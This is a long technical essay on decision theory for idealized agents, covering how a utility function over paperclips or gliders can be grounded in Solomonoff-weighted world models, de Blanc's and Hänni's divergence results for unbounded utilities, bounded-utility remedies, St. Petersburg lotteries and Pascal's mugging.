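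Suppose a warehouse contains 1,000 paperclips in a random heap, and it takes 60 bits to give the position and orientation of each, or 60,000 bits in all. A program that computes our universe takes 1,000 bits, and another 5,000 are enough to find the warehouse and read off the paperclips, for a total of 6,000 bits. Someone could also interpret a rock's particles as the same heap, but the particles have nothing to do with the paperclips, so the decoding itself must contain all 60,000 bits. Including the program for the universe, the rock interpretation takes at least 61,000 bits, so it gets at most 2^−55,000 times the weight of reading the paperclips from the warehouse.

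This works because the heap is complicated. A tidy row of 1,000 paperclips might take only 300 bits to print, and a decoding that contains the tidy row is shorter than one that reads the warehouse. But the output of a program that just prints the row doesn't depend on any rock or universe it is given, so it is the same whatever a UDT agent does, and the agent can ignore it. Comparing policies therefore recovers some of what Chalmers wanted, since the agent responds only to paperclips that would have been different if it had acted differently.

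Some bad decodings pass both tests. A program could compute the universe, find a certain light switch, and print the tidy row if the switch is on and an empty room if it is off. If finding the switch takes 200 bits, the whole program takes 1,500, and its weight is 2^4,500 times that of the program that reads the warehouse. An opposite program prints the row when the switch is off. If the two programs are exactly the same length, they cancel. If the opposite program is one bit longer, half of the first program's weight remains, which is still vastly more than the warehouse program's. Unless other programs make up the difference, the agent will care more about the switch than about the paperclips. The length penalty rules out decodings that contain a complicated heap of paperclips, but not short ones that print a simple row depending on a switch.

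### Objections to the glider construction

The glider maximizer relies on this penalty. One critic thought that if the encoding f had to recognize gliders in physics, including gliders on a computer, defining f would be most of the work. If inference had to find them instead, it would probably return a model of physics with no higher levels, and any higher levels it did return might not be the ones people use. Kosoy replied to both points that the programs in the Solomonoff sum do the searching, as with the gliders on the reader's computer.

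The critic also worried that random noise could look like a history of the Game of Life. It can, but rarely. The light cone up to step 10 has 1,771 cells, and all but the first have to obey the rules. In a record of coin flips, each of these does so with probability 1/2, so the chance that they all do is 2^−1,770, or about 10^−533. Kosoy's more general answer was that noise doesn't depend on the agent's action, so it can't affect the agent's choice.

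The critic then asked about a perverse encoding that shows gliders only if the universe has some silly property, since the agent might end up caring about that property. Kosoy replied that f matches histories and bit sequences one to one, so it can't create or destroy information. For example, the bits 0110 become dead, live, live, dead if 1 means a live cell, and live, dead, dead, live if 0 does. If a cell is live when the number of 1s so far is odd, they become dead, live, dead, dead. Under each encoding, some programs print gliders and others don't, and Kosoy expected the agent's actions to have very similar effects on the number of gliders.

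The critic objected that an encoding could give extra weight to histories in which the agent responds to what it sees with some silly action. Kosoy agreed that this was possible but said that such an encoding would have to be about as complicated as a programming language that produced the same behaviour. That puts f in no worse a position than the Solomonoff measure. However, the critic had already noted that evidence will eventually correct bad predictions caused by an odd language but cannot correct what the agent values.

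The critic preferred to give the agent's hypotheses access to a ready-made simulator of the Game of Life. If some part of the world runs the game, a hypothesis that calls the simulator should be shorter than one that doesn't. People could then find where the best hypothesis calls it and count the gliders there. But a hypothesis can include its own simulator and be only slightly longer, especially if cosmic rays occasionally flip a cell in the real computer and the ready-made simulator no longer fits exactly. The critic suggested making the ready-made simulator need less computation, or letting it supply information that is available nowhere else, but admitted that both changes have serious flaws. The problem would be worse for paperclips, because no simulator of everyday objects fits a real workshop exactly.

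### Concepts that survive a change of model

One can ask which concepts must reappear in any good model of the same things, instead of searching for paperclips in an arbitrary program. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem about this. It considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to two observables, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them using completely different latent variables. A latent variable is a quantity that an agent uses in its model without observing it directly, such as the bias of a coin.

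The theorem assumes that once the value of either agent's latent variable is known, the observable X₁ provides no further information about the observable X₂. Wentworth and Lorell call this condition mediation. Alice wants a guarantee that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating variable Bob uses. She has it if and only if her variable also satisfies redundancy, which means that X₁ alone determines its value and so does X₂ alone. A variable that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent.

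If Alice can read her variable's value off either observable, then that value is information the observables share. Bob's variable accounts for everything they share, so it must determine that value too. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ as his latent variable, since X₁ trivially accounts for its own connection with X₂, or he could use X₂. Alice's variable can therefore be a function of whatever Bob chooses only if it is a function of each observable.

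The conditions don't have to hold exactly. If mediation fails by at most ε₁ bits and redundancy by at most ε₂, knowing Bob's variable leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's. In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches usually agree, and knowing the second result leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first. Someone who describes the coin only by its bias can therefore recover Carol's result with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

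Temperature is another of their examples, which helps de Blanc's temperature agent. In a gas at equilibrium, any reasonably large chunk gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and distant chunks are nearly independent once the temperature is known. If a quantum model makes the same predictions about two chunks and explains what they have in common, some function of its terms must give the temperature, at least approximately.

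Paperclips fit the conditions less well. Suppose Alice photographs a tray of paperclips, shakes it thoroughly and photographs it again. If every paperclip is visible, she can count them in either photograph, so their number satisfies redundancy. But it fails mediation, because the photographs share other information. Suppose the paperclips are all small or all large, with equal probability whatever their number. Someone who knows the number can still learn the size from one photograph and predict it in the other, so the number leaves out one bit of information that the photographs share.

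So the number of paperclips is not a natural latent, but the theorem's proof still covers it. The argument that Bob's variable must determine whatever both observables reveal uses only redundancy on Alice's side. If Bob's model accounts for everything the two photographs share, the number of paperclips is a function of his variable, even if he describes the tray entirely in terms of quantum fields. This supports the hope that a goal about paperclips can still apply after the physics in which it was first stated has been replaced.

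The theorem guarantees that a suitable function exists but doesn't provide a way to find it. Wentworth and Lorell note that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents, and that some observables have no natural latent at all. The theorem also requires the agents to agree about the observables, but people often adopt a new theory because it predicts something different. In De Blanc's corridor example, walking from one end to the other takes three moves in the old model and four in the new one, so the theorem does not apply if the observables are the agent's sightings along such a walk.

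An average uncertainty in bits can also hide the cases that a maximizer would look for. Suppose one tray in a thousand contains tiny loops of wire, and Bob's variable leaves a 50% chance that Alice would count them as paperclips. These trays add only 0.001 bits to the average. But an agent that can easily make such loops could fill every tray with them, making the translation useless.

Finally, the theorem starts from observables that Alice and Bob share because they are describing the same tray. The ideal agent's utility function also has to assign a value to programs whose worlds contain no trays or photographs, where there are no shared observables. For those worlds, the designer still has to choose a decoding and a penalty that keeps the decoding from finding paperclips in everything.

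## Does expected value stay finite over all describable worlds?

Suppose a designer has solved the grounding problem, so that the utility function counts paperclips correctly in every world. The agent must still multiply each world's count by its weight and sum the results over all programs, and the total may be infinite. Kosoy's glider maximizer avoids this because its utility has an upper bound, which Yudkowsky's paperclip maximizer lacks.

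The expected value can be infinite because a short program can describe a world in which a single paperclip lasts forever, and that world contains infinitely many paperclip-seconds. It can also be infinite when every world contains only a finite number.

### Short programs for enormous worlds

Numbers can grow much faster than their descriptions. A program that makes 10^1,000,000 paperclips may need only about 20 bits more than one that makes 10^10, since the two differ only in an exponent. The extra bits divide the weight by about a million, while the number of paperclips goes up by a factor of 10^999,990.

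Kaarel Hänni turns this into an argument about the Solomonoff measure in *The trouble with unbounded utility functions*, a work in progress. He describes a program that begins with a recording of everything the agent has observed so far, so it fits every past observation. The program then takes a number m, computes a much larger number f(m) in a workspace that is not part of the world, and simulates a long, happy human life f(m) times. Utility in his example is proportional to the number of such lives. For a paperclip maximizer, the program would instead make f(m) paperclips that each last for a second.

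Hänni uses f(m) = m↑↑↑m. One arrow means an ordinary power, so 3↑3 is 27. Two arrows stack powers, so 3↑↑3 is 3^(3^3) = 3^27, or about 7.6 trillion. Three arrows repeat the stacking, so 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 3s about 7.6 trillion levels high.

Everything in the program except m takes C bits. C may be huge because of the recording, but it doesn't depend on m. Hänni counts another log₂ m bits for writing m, which gives the program a weight of 2^−C/m. The worlds in this family contribute 2^−C · Σ f(m)/m to the expected number of paperclips, and this sum is infinite.

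The figure of log₂ m bits is slightly too low. No program may be the beginning of another, so this one also has to mark where m ends. With only log₂ m bits, the weights would be proportional to 1/m, and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite total, while the weights of all programs together can't exceed 1. A simple way to mark the end is to put zeros in front of the binary digits of m, one fewer than the number of digits. For example, 1,000 has ten binary digits, so its code is nine zeros followed by those ten digits, or 19 bits. This code never needs more than 2 log₂ m + 1 bits, so the weight is at least 2^−C/(2m²).

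Dividing by m² instead of m doesn't change Hänni's conclusion, because his f grows far faster than the argument requires. The table shows this for weights of 1/m², omitting the constant factor.

| Paperclips in world m | Contribution of world m | Total for the first million worlds | Total for all worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| √m | 1/m^1.5 | 2.61 | 2.61 |
| m | 1/m | 14.4 | infinite |
| m² | 1 | 1,000,000 | infinite |
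| 2^m | 2^m/m² | about 10^301,018 | infinite |

A large C doesn't make the sum finite either. If the recording takes a million bits, every term shrinks by a factor of about 10^301,030, but an infinite sum divided by a fixed number is still infinite.

Hänni thinks the argument doesn't need the separate workspace, since computing a large number shouldn't change a world's value much even if the computation counts as real. Utility also doesn't have to be proportional to a count. If some worlds have provably enormous utility under the agent's utility function, the program can search for one in the workspace and then run it.

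For a paperclip maximizer, every action has infinite expected utility, so bending wire and melting down the factory get the same score. A UDT agent can ignore Hänni's worlds, because they contain the same number of paperclips whatever the agent does. But it can't ignore worlds whose slightly longer programs call its decision algorithm and make f(m) paperclips only if the answer is "bend", or only if the answer is "melt". The difference in value between the two answers is then a sum with infinitely many enormous positive terms and infinitely many enormous negative ones, and the result depends on the order in which the agent adds them.

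### De Blanc's theorem

Hänni's argument uses the Solomonoff weights. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, had already proved a result that covers every weighting in a much larger class, so an agent does not necessarily avoid the problem by using weights that fall faster.

In his setting, the environment is a function that takes a natural number from the agent and returns another. The agent has tried a finite set of inputs and knows what came back, and it is now considering an untested input k. The theorem has three conditions:

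- The agent's hypotheses include every computable function that returns an answer for each input and agrees with all the results so far.
- Each of these hypotheses has a positive probability. The probabilities may be uncomputable, but there must be a computable rule that takes any program and gives a positive lower bound on the probability of the function it computes. The Solomonoff weights satisfy this condition, since anyone can measure a program's length n and calculate 2^−n.
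- The utility function U assigns a number to each possible result, and the size of that number is at least as large as some computable function with no upper limit.

Under these conditions, the expected utility of k, which is Σ p(f) · U(f(k)) over all hypotheses f, does not converge.

The proof uses a list of all programs, numbered from 0. Let B(x) be the largest number that any of the programs from 0 to x returns when given k, ignoring those that never halt. This function resembles the Busy Beaver function, which measures the most that a halting program of a given size can do. B is uncomputable because no program can determine in general which programs will halt.

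De Blanc first shows that B overtakes every computable function infinitely often. If B overtook some computable function only finitely often, adding a large enough constant to that function would give a computable function F that is always greater than B. But some program contains its own position p in the list of programs and returns F(p) on every input. B(p) is the largest answer from any program up to p, including this one, so B(p) is at least F(p), which contradicts F always being greater than B.

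Next, he turns every program n into a hypothesis about the environment, G(n). For inputs the agent has already tested, G(n) returns the known results. For any other input, G(n) runs program n on k to get a number N, then looks for the first result whose utility is provably at least N in size. Such a result exists because the utility function has no upper limit. So if program n halts, G(n) is a legitimate hypothesis that fits all the evidence.

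The last step compares utility with probability. For each x, let 1/q(x) be no greater than the smallest of the lower bounds on the probabilities of G(0) to G(x). Since q is computable, B(x) is at least q(x) for infinitely many x. For each such x, the program that produces B(x) gives a hypothesis whose utility has an absolute value of at least B(x) and whose probability is at least 1/q(x). If q(x) were 10^15 and B(x) were 10^40, that hypothesis would add a term with an absolute value of at least 10^25 to the sum.

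Infinitely many terms are therefore at least 1 in size. A sum converges only if its terms shrink towards zero, so this sum does not converge. De Blanc concludes that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

Making the weights fall faster doesn't help, because B eventually grows faster than any computable weights can decline. Even if an agent gave program number n a weight of 2^−(2^n), the terms would still not shrink.

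One LessWrong commenter thought this result was easy to oversell, because it depends on being able to compute a lower bound on a program's probability without knowing whether the program ever returns anything. The proof does need this condition, and probabilities that violate it can behave much better. However, the standard weighting by description length meets it automatically.

### Repeated interaction

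An agent that acts only once is unrealistic, so *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the theorem to an agent that, like AIXI, acts and receives a perception in every cycle. Utility is now a function of the whole infinite sequence of perceptions, and the agent evaluates policies instead of single inputs.

The new condition is that utility is "computably unbounded from above". This means that a program can read the beginning of a sequence and, in some cases, report a minimum utility that holds however the sequence continues, and that these minimums have no upper limit. Suppose an agent's utility is the number of camera images that show a paperclip. After 500 such images, its utility will be at least 500 whatever it sees later.

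De Blanc proves that the expected utility of every policy is then either undefined or +∞. If utility is also computably unbounded from below, expected utility is undefined. The environments in the proof replay the agent's past perceptions and then produce a sequence with high utility, whatever the agent does.

Learning doesn't rule out these environments, because each one assigned probability 1 to everything the agent has seen. By Bayes' rule, its probability can only have stayed the same or risen. An agent can therefore run many experiments and still be unable to calculate a finite expected utility for the next day.

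A commenter in a LessWrong discussion objected that the definition assumes the result, because it makes utility go to infinity in every possible sequence. This seems to be a misreading, since the definition requires only that some sequences begin in a way that guarantees a high utility. It allows the agent whose camera never shows a paperclip to have a utility of 0.

### From perceptions to worlds

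An agent that values camera images doesn't value paperclips. De Blanc defines utility on perceptions, which he calls perhaps the most philosophically questionable assumption in the paper. He compares it to assuming that people care about their perceptions of their families instead of the families themselves. He says his main result doesn't apply to other utility functions, though someone might be able to generalize it.

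The 2007 paper also defines utility on the results the environment returns, but its proof doesn't use the fact that the agent perceives them. The proof requires a computable procedure that takes any number N and produces a hypothesis that fits the evidence and has a utility of at least N. For a utility function on worlds, the procedure can produce a program that replays the agent's observations and then makes N paperclips. The rest of the proof works with worlds in place of results.

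The recipe needs only one family of worlds in which the utility function counts the paperclips. The function doesn't have to identify paperclips in quantum fields or be computable in general, because a lower bound on utility is enough. Yudkowsky's paperclip maximizer, for example, has an uncomputable utility function if the universe can last forever, but after a million paperclip-seconds its utility is certainly at least a million.

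The divergence also remains if a designer insists on steel paperclips made of iron atoms. The program then has to compute worlds with iron atoms, which increases C by a fixed amount. The total is still infinite as long as the utility function counts arbitrarily many paperclips in some describable worlds.

Someone in the same discussions doubted that the distinction between perceptions and outcomes mattered, since an agent can average the utility of outcomes over its beliefs to get a utility for each sequence of perceptions. With an unbounded utility function, this conversion fails for the same reason the sum over worlds does. Hänni's family of worlds includes some that fit any given sequence of perceptions, so the average is infinite for every sequence.

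### A counterexample that left out hypotheses

A LessWrong contributor who found the 2007 proof too hard to follow tried to refute it with an example. He set utility equal to the environment's output, which is unbounded, chose a well-behaved list of functions as the possible worlds, and gave them probabilities that made the sum converge.

Critics replied that he couldn't choose the list. The theorem requires it to include every computable function that agrees with the results so far, and any function on his list has countless variants that agree on the tested inputs and differ elsewhere. One critic wrote down a variant that matched the fourth function on the list for every tested input and returned −k for every other input k. No observation distinguished the two, so both had to be hypotheses. The contributor accepted this and marked his example as mistaken.

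To keep its expected value finite, an agent would need to give zero probability to hypotheses it has no evidence against, such as the hypothesis that the laws of physics will hold on every day except one. Most people ignore that hypothesis, but the usual construction includes it because a program can describe it.

Another participant suggested choosing the probabilities to suit the utilities, by giving hypothesis number n a probability proportional to 2^−n/U(n). Each hypothesis would then contribute an amount proportional to 2^−n, and the sum would be finite. But some of the programs never halt, so U(n) has no value for them, and nobody can compute the lower bound that the theorem requires on the probabilities of the others. The theorem therefore doesn't apply.

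The suggestion works mathematically, but it makes the agent's beliefs depend on its wishes. A paperclip maximizer would consider a universe full of paperclips unlikely because it would be good, and a staple maximizer with the same evidence would disagree. A commenter on *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, a post by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, defended the general idea, arguing that unbounded utilities are acceptable if the agent gives extreme outcomes low enough probabilities to keep its expected utility finite. This is true, but an agent that uses the Solomonoff measure doesn't meet the condition, because the measure gives Hänni's worlds a probability of about 1/m² however many paperclips they contain.

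### Why discounting helps only sometimes

Discounting keeps every expected utility finite if there is a single limit on how many paperclips any world can contain at any step. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, counted from step 0, the weights add up to 10. If the limit is 1,000 paperclips, utility can't exceed 10,000, even in a world with an endless supply of them.

Without the limit on each step, discounting would not keep the expected value finite. If world m in Hänni's family makes all its f(m) paperclips at step 1 and destroys them immediately afterwards, its discounted utility is 0.9 · f(m), so the sum over worlds is still infinite.

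In a dispute about the 2009 paper, a commenter proposed a discount factor that shrinks faster than utility grows. For example, if a world contains at most 2^t paperclips at step t, a discount factor of 1/3^t gives a total of at most 2/3 + 4/9 + 8/27 + …, which is 2. The commenter required each possible sequence to obey some exponential limit only from some step onwards, and expected every realistic sequence to do so.

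This makes the total finite within each world, but not the average over worlds, because the limit can start to apply arbitrarily late in each world. For every m, the world that makes f(m) paperclips at step 1 and none later satisfies the commenter's condition. Another participant had already pointed out that the number of paperclips grows across hypotheses rather than over time.

Kosoy's discount keeps expected value finite because her reference model, the Game of Life, limits how many gliders the light cone can contain at each step. A designer of a paperclip maximizer could get the same guarantee from a reference model with a maximum speed and a minimum size for paperclips. But the guarantee would hold only if the utility function evaluated every world through that model. If it counted paperclips directly in each world's own physics, the guarantee would fail, because some programs describe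 a physics with no maximum speed.

### Fewer worlds, or stranger utilities

De Blanc lists two alternatives to bounded utility for an agent that values perceptions. The agent could consider fewer hypotheses or have an uncomputable utility function.

An agent that considers only programs of up to 10,000 bits has a finite number of hypotheses, so its expected utility is finite if every world contains finitely many paperclips. But limiting program length doesn't exclude large numbers. If Hänni's fixed part takes 9,000 bits, the remaining bits allow values of m with more than 100 digits, and the number of paperclips in a world with m = 3 is already too large for anyone to write down in ordinary notation. One commenter dismissed the question as fantasy mathematics, since we can forget about most things after the heat death of the universe. The reply was that a problem that arises at infinity may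 also arise at a size an agent could actually reach.

A gentler restriction would reduce a program's weight in proportion to its running time, so an n-bit program that takes T steps would get weight 2^−n/T. If a program needs at least one step for every paperclip-second it produces, it contributes at most 2^−n, and all the contributions together are at most 1. De Blanc's theorem doesn't apply, because no algorithm can compute a positive lower bound on 1/T for every program that halts. Even a universe that takes 10^120 steps to compute loses only as much weight as it would from 399 extra bits. But worlds that never end would get no weight, and the agent would need a reason to believe that the real world takes little computation. Whether an agent may leave worlds out in this way is a separate question.

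De Blanc's example of an uncomputable utility is the description length of everything an agent perceives. Description lengths have no upper limit, but he says the expected utility of any policy is finite. The idea is that a program can't produce something much more complicated than itself. This works for the weighting he uses as an illustration elsewhere in the paper, which gives program number i on the list a weight of 2^−i. That program's output has a description length of at most about log₂ i, and Σ 2^−i · log₂ i is finite.

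The example fails with the Solomonoff measure. A more efficient code than the one above writes the number m in roughly log₂ m + 2 log₂ log₂ m bits, which gives m a weight of about 1/(m · (log₂ m)²). Most numbers m have a description length of about log₂ m, so each contributes about 1/(m · log₂ m). The sum of these contributions grows without bound, though extremely slowly.

Even where it works, this remedy wouldn't help an agent that wants paperclips. The argument is weaker against description length because no short program can be relied on to produce outputs with ever higher description lengths, whereas a short program can easily produce ever more paperclips. The designer could instead have the agent value the description length of the number of paperclips. But 10^100 has a shorter description than most 40-digit numbers, so the agent would often give up nearly all its paperclips to make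 the exact number harder to describe.

### Comparing actions without finite expected values

Perhaps the agent doesn't need a finite expected value. The standard justification for maximizing expected utility is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who derived the rule from a few conditions on preferences between lotteries. *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* points out that the theorem doesn't show an agent must follow the rule when a lottery has infinitely many outcomes. An agent with unbounded utility might therefore maximize expected utility when there are finitely many outcomes and use some other method when there are infinitely many.

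Christiano's post shows that few other methods could work. He assumes only a preference relation between lotteries, without a utility function or a formula for expected value, and shows that the relation can't satisfy three conditions at once. The first is that no two lotteries are each better than the other. The second is that there is an endless series of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the one before. The third, which he calls Dominance, is that replacing the prizes in a lottery with better ones makes the lottery better, even if it has infinitely many prizes.

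The conflict appears when the prizes are 1 paperclip, then 3, 9, 27, and so on. An agent that values paperclips linearly prefers a 50% chance of the next prize, and otherwise nothing, to the current prize for certain. Let L be a lottery that pays 1 paperclip with probability 1/2, 3 with probability 1/4, 9 with probability 1/8, and so on.

If we replace each prize in L with an even chance of the next prize, every replacement is an improvement, so by Dominance the new lottery is better than L. But the new lottery gives nothing with probability 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + …, which is 1/2. It gives 3 paperclips with probability 1/4, 9 with probability 1/8, and so on, just like L. The only difference is that it gives nothing where L gives 1 paperclip, so by Dominance it is also worse than L.

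*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) uses the St. Petersburg game to show how such preferences can affect an agent's decisions. In this game, someone flips a coin until it lands heads and pays 2^n paperclips if that happens on flip n. If the game paid nothing after flip n, its expected value would be n paperclips, one for each of the first n flips. The full game is better than any of these shortened games, so it is worth more than any finite number of paperclips, even though it always pays a finite number.

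Using infinite numbers as utilities doesn't solve this. A prize worth more than every finite number of paperclips is better than anything the game will pay, so it is better than the game. A prize worth no more than some finite number of paperclips is worse than the game, so no prize has exactly the game's value, whatever kind of number the agent uses. The simplest kind, a single symbol ∞, also has the drawback of giving a 1% chance of playing the game the same value as a certainty of playing it.

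Suppose the agent owns a ticket, A, for one St. Petersburg game with prizes in paperclips. Someone in a distant town offers to exchange A for a ticket, B, for a separate game, plus 100 paperclips. The trip uses up only 50 paperclips, so the agent goes. When it arrives, it learns that B's coin landed heads on the fourth flip, which makes B worth 16 paperclips. The expected value of A is still infinite, so the agent refuses to trade it for 116 paperclips and goes home. Any other result for B would have led to the same decision. The agent followed its preferences at each step and ended up with 50 fewer paperclips than if it had stayed at home.

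Russell and Isaacs trace the loss to a violation of the Countable Sure Thing Principle, which applies when the possibilities are divided into a finite or countably infinite list of cases. If one option is at least as good as another in every case, it must be at least as good overall. If it is also strictly better in some case with positive probability, it must be strictly better overall. Whatever ticket A turns out to pay, the agent would prefer an unplayed B, and whatever B turns out to pay, it would prefer an unplayed A. The principle therefore implies that each ticket is better than the other, so no consistent ranking of the two can satisfy it.

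Leonard Savage's standard theory includes the same principle for finitely many cases. Russell and Isaacs argue that the usual reasons for accepting the finite version also apply to the infinite version. An agent that violates either version can end up with a plan sure to be worse than another available plan, pay to avoid free information, and reject advice from a friend who shares its goals and knows more.

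However, the principle requires only that no endless series of prospects keeps at least doubling in value relative to some baseline, which is a weaker condition than bounded utility. Russell and Isaacs give the example of someone for whom a trip to the aquarium is infinitely better than a trip to the park. She always prefers the option with the higher chance of the aquarium and considers the park only to break ties. No single scale of real numbers can represent her preferences, but because the only outcomes are the aquarium, the park and staying at home, no series of prospects can keep doubling in value. Russell (2020) proves in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries* that lists of bounded numbers can represent all preferences the principle permits. The agent compares the lists entry by entry until it finds a difference.

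A paperclip maximizer could use such a list to value paperclips above all else and consider staples only to break ties. But the first entry would have to be bounded, so the theory rules out an agent for which twice as many paperclips are always twice as good. For that agent, value would grow without limit as the number of paperclips kept doubling.

### Defences of unbounded utility

*Utility need not be bounded* argues that it is a mistake to infer from Savage's axioms that utility must be bounded. The post describes modified axioms that allow every case Savage's do, as well as some with unbounded utility. It compares utility to the area under a curve. Mathematicians accept that some curves have no well-defined area, rather than declaring that all numbers are bounded. Similarly, the modified axioms allow the St. Petersburg game to have infinite value but don't cover some other games, such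 as one in which every second prize is a loss.

A critic compared excluding the wilder games to solving a voting paradox by refusing to consider the elections that cause it. Some people give these games a small probability and have preferences about them, and the axioms ignore those preferences. The author answered that Savage excludes even more. That is a fair defence against someone who relies on Savage, but it doesn't help the ideal agent, whose prior already contains wild games that nobody offered it.

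Demski notes that the Jeffrey-Bolker framework allows unbounded utility but requires every event to have a finite value. Gambles in this framework are part of the world, and a theorist can't construct them at will, so an agent's world may not contain a St. Petersburg game. Demski's event view could therefore accommodate a goal that is linear in paperclips, but only if probabilities fall quickly enough as the number of paperclips grows. If the agent took its probabilities from the Solomonoff measure, the event "there is at least one paperclip" would have an infinite value, which the framework forbids.

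Russell and Isaacs are unsure of their conclusion, because they find both the argument for their principle and a counterexample to it strong. The counterexample is a Methuselah who would pay a dollar for any chance of living longer, however small, if the number of extra years were large enough. His preferences seem reasonable, but they lead to the same trouble as the St. Petersburg tickets.

### What bounded utility guarantees

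If utility never exceeds M in size, no expected utility can exceed M either, because the weights add up to at most 1. For instance, a designer could set the utility of N paperclips to N/(N + 10^12) instead of N. The agent would still prefer more paperclips to fewer when the outcomes are certain, but its attitude to risk would change. A trillion paperclips would have a utility of 0.5, so the agent would rather have them for certain than take an even chance of any larger number.

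Bounded utility doesn't guarantee a best policy. Wyeth and Hutter give a version of the button that is worth more the later the agent presses it. Utility lies between 0 and 1, so every policy has a finite expected utility, but no policy is best. They prove that a best policy exists if utility is also continuous. This means that histories that agree for long enough must have nearly the same utility.

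In their setting, continuity also implies boundedness. Suppose a utility function on histories had no upper limit. Then we could pick a history with utility above 1, another with utility above 2, and so on. The agent has finitely many actions and percepts, so infinitely many of these histories must begin with the same first cycle. Infinitely many of those must share a second cycle, and so on without end. Together, the shared cycles form a complete history. Among the histories we picked, there is a sequence that agrees with this one for longer and longer while its utilities rise without limit. If the function were continuous, those utilities would instead approach the finite utility of the shared history. The same argument works for a function with no lower limit.

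A related difficulty is that some programs stop producing percepts after a while, so the probabilities of all possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. One interpretation is that the missing probability is the chance that the agent dies, which requires a utility for histories that end. Wyeth and Hutter suggest treating it as ignorance about what comes next and, in their main alternative, assuming the worst continuation. If an agent counts paperclip images and can't lose any it has counted, the worst continuation shows no more of them, so a history that breaks off is worth the count so far.

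This pessimism doesn't ensure that an unbounded utility function has a finite expected value, because it applies only to the missing probability. Hänni's worlds keep producing percepts, and their predictions have no missing probability. For non-negative utility functions without an upper limit, Wyeth and Hutter's pessimistic average is always defined, but it can be infinite.

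## Do tiny differences between huge theories decide every choice?

An agent can have a finite expected value for every action and still choose in a way that looks absurd. To compare actions a and b, it needs only the difference between their expected values,

D = Σ P(h) · [U(h, a) − U(h, b)].

The sum runs over all theories h about which world is real. P(h) is the weight of theory h, and U(h, a) is the number of paperclips in its world if the agent takes action a. The agent takes a if D is positive and b if D is negative. A theory that predicts the same number of paperclips either way adds nothing to D, and a single theory that describes a vast world can contribute nearly all of it.

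Suppose a is certain to put one more paperclip in the warehouse, and b isn't. Under a theory with weight 2^−500, or about 3 × 10^−151, the world also holds 10^(10^6) paperclips, a 1 followed by a million zeros, and b raises that number by one part in 10^1000, which is 10^999,000 more paperclips. Multiplying by the weight shortens this 999,001-digit number by only 151 digits, to about 3 × 10^998,849, so the agent takes b.

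This problem is separate from divergence, since it can arise even when the agent considers only two theories. An agent that kept its sums finite by ignoring programs longer than 10,000 bits would still take b.

If we add a 501-bit theory under which b destroys 10^999,000 paperclips, it cancels only half of the gain, because its weight is half that of the 500-bit theory. That leaves b ahead by about 1.5 × 10^998,849 paperclips. Even equal lengths wouldn't ensure a tie, because many programs can compute the same world and their weights add up. If one of the two theories had a single extra program of a million bits, the difference would be about 10^697,970 paperclips. The extra program would have to be longer than about 3.3 million bits to matter less than the paperclip in the warehouse. Nobody can compute Solomonoff weights to that precision, so the agent may have no idea which action is better,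 even though it knows exactly what each does in the warehouse.

### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky raised this problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our simulated world to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people, far more than Hänni's 3↑↑↑3. The stranger's story has a long formal description, because it needs an outer world, a gigantic computer and someone with access to it, but the number itself takes very few bits to describe. Yudkowsky imagines a probability written as a decimal point followed by a string of zeros as long as the Bible, and notes that multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by it leaves the number practically unchanged.

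The name refers to Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of an infinite reward in heaven outweighs anything a believer gives up on earth. A common reply is that many gods with conflicting demands are possible, and because their rewards are all infinite, it is easy to argue that they cancel. Huge finite numbers don't cancel so easily. Yudkowsky's concern was an AI that calculates the probabilities. A person would dismiss the stranger's claim, but an AI would do so only if its code made it. If the probabilities don't cancel exactly, the tiny difference that remains will determine what the AI does.

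This works only if the stakes are extraordinarily large. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky considers a stranger who offers to save a googol lives, or 10^100. The stranger's story plausibly takes more than 332 bits to describe, which would give it a weight below about 10^−100 and make the expected number of lives saved less than one. But to offset an offer of a googolplex lives, or 10 to the power of a googol, the story would have to take about a googol bits, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Bostrom's version of the mugging used only a quintillion days of happiness, and Yudkowsky says he would happily give that stranger a probability below 1 in 10^18.

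Some commenters would treat the stranger like a swindler. Anyone who invents a threat can just as easily invent a larger one, so larger numbers should make the threat less believable. That may be a good reason not to pay, but it doesn't help with theories that nobody is promoting, which the agent can think of on its own. The stranger's theory may not be the most important one. For example, the five dollars might save a child who grows up to discover a way into other dimensions, where a googolplex people need rescuing. This isn't obviously less likely than the stranger's story.

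### Whether opposite theories cancel

One commenter observed that typing "QWERTYUIOP" might cause near-infinite suffering in some outer world, but it might equally prevent such suffering, and there is no reason to think either is more likely. On this view, for every theory in which an action does enormous good, there is an opposite theory in which it does equal harm, so the agent can ignore both.

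However, the agent has to calculate the weights, and they need not be equal. What the stranger says is also evidence, if only because people keep their word slightly more often than chance would suggest. In the warehouse example, if a remark makes the 500-bit theory just one part in a million more likely than its exact opposite, the difference is still worth about 3 × 10^998,843 paperclips.

A designer could force a tie by choosing a programming language in which the first bit of every program says whether to swap the effects of a and b from now on. Every theory then has an opposite of the same length, and past observations can't distinguish the two. The ordinary theory that bending wire makes paperclips would have an opposite too, so D would be zero for every pair of actions treated this way, and the agent would have no reason to bend wire. Cancellation has to hold only for the strange theories,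 and nobody in these discussions derived that from the weights.

Another hope is that the huge theories mostly agree with the ordinary ones. A forum participant illustrated this with a series of theories whose probabilities start at 1/2 and halve each time. Under the first theory, action a yields a utility of 2 and action b yields 1. With each further theory, a's utility is multiplied by 10 and b's by 5. Action a is better under every theory, so it doesn't matter which theory dominates the expected utility sum.

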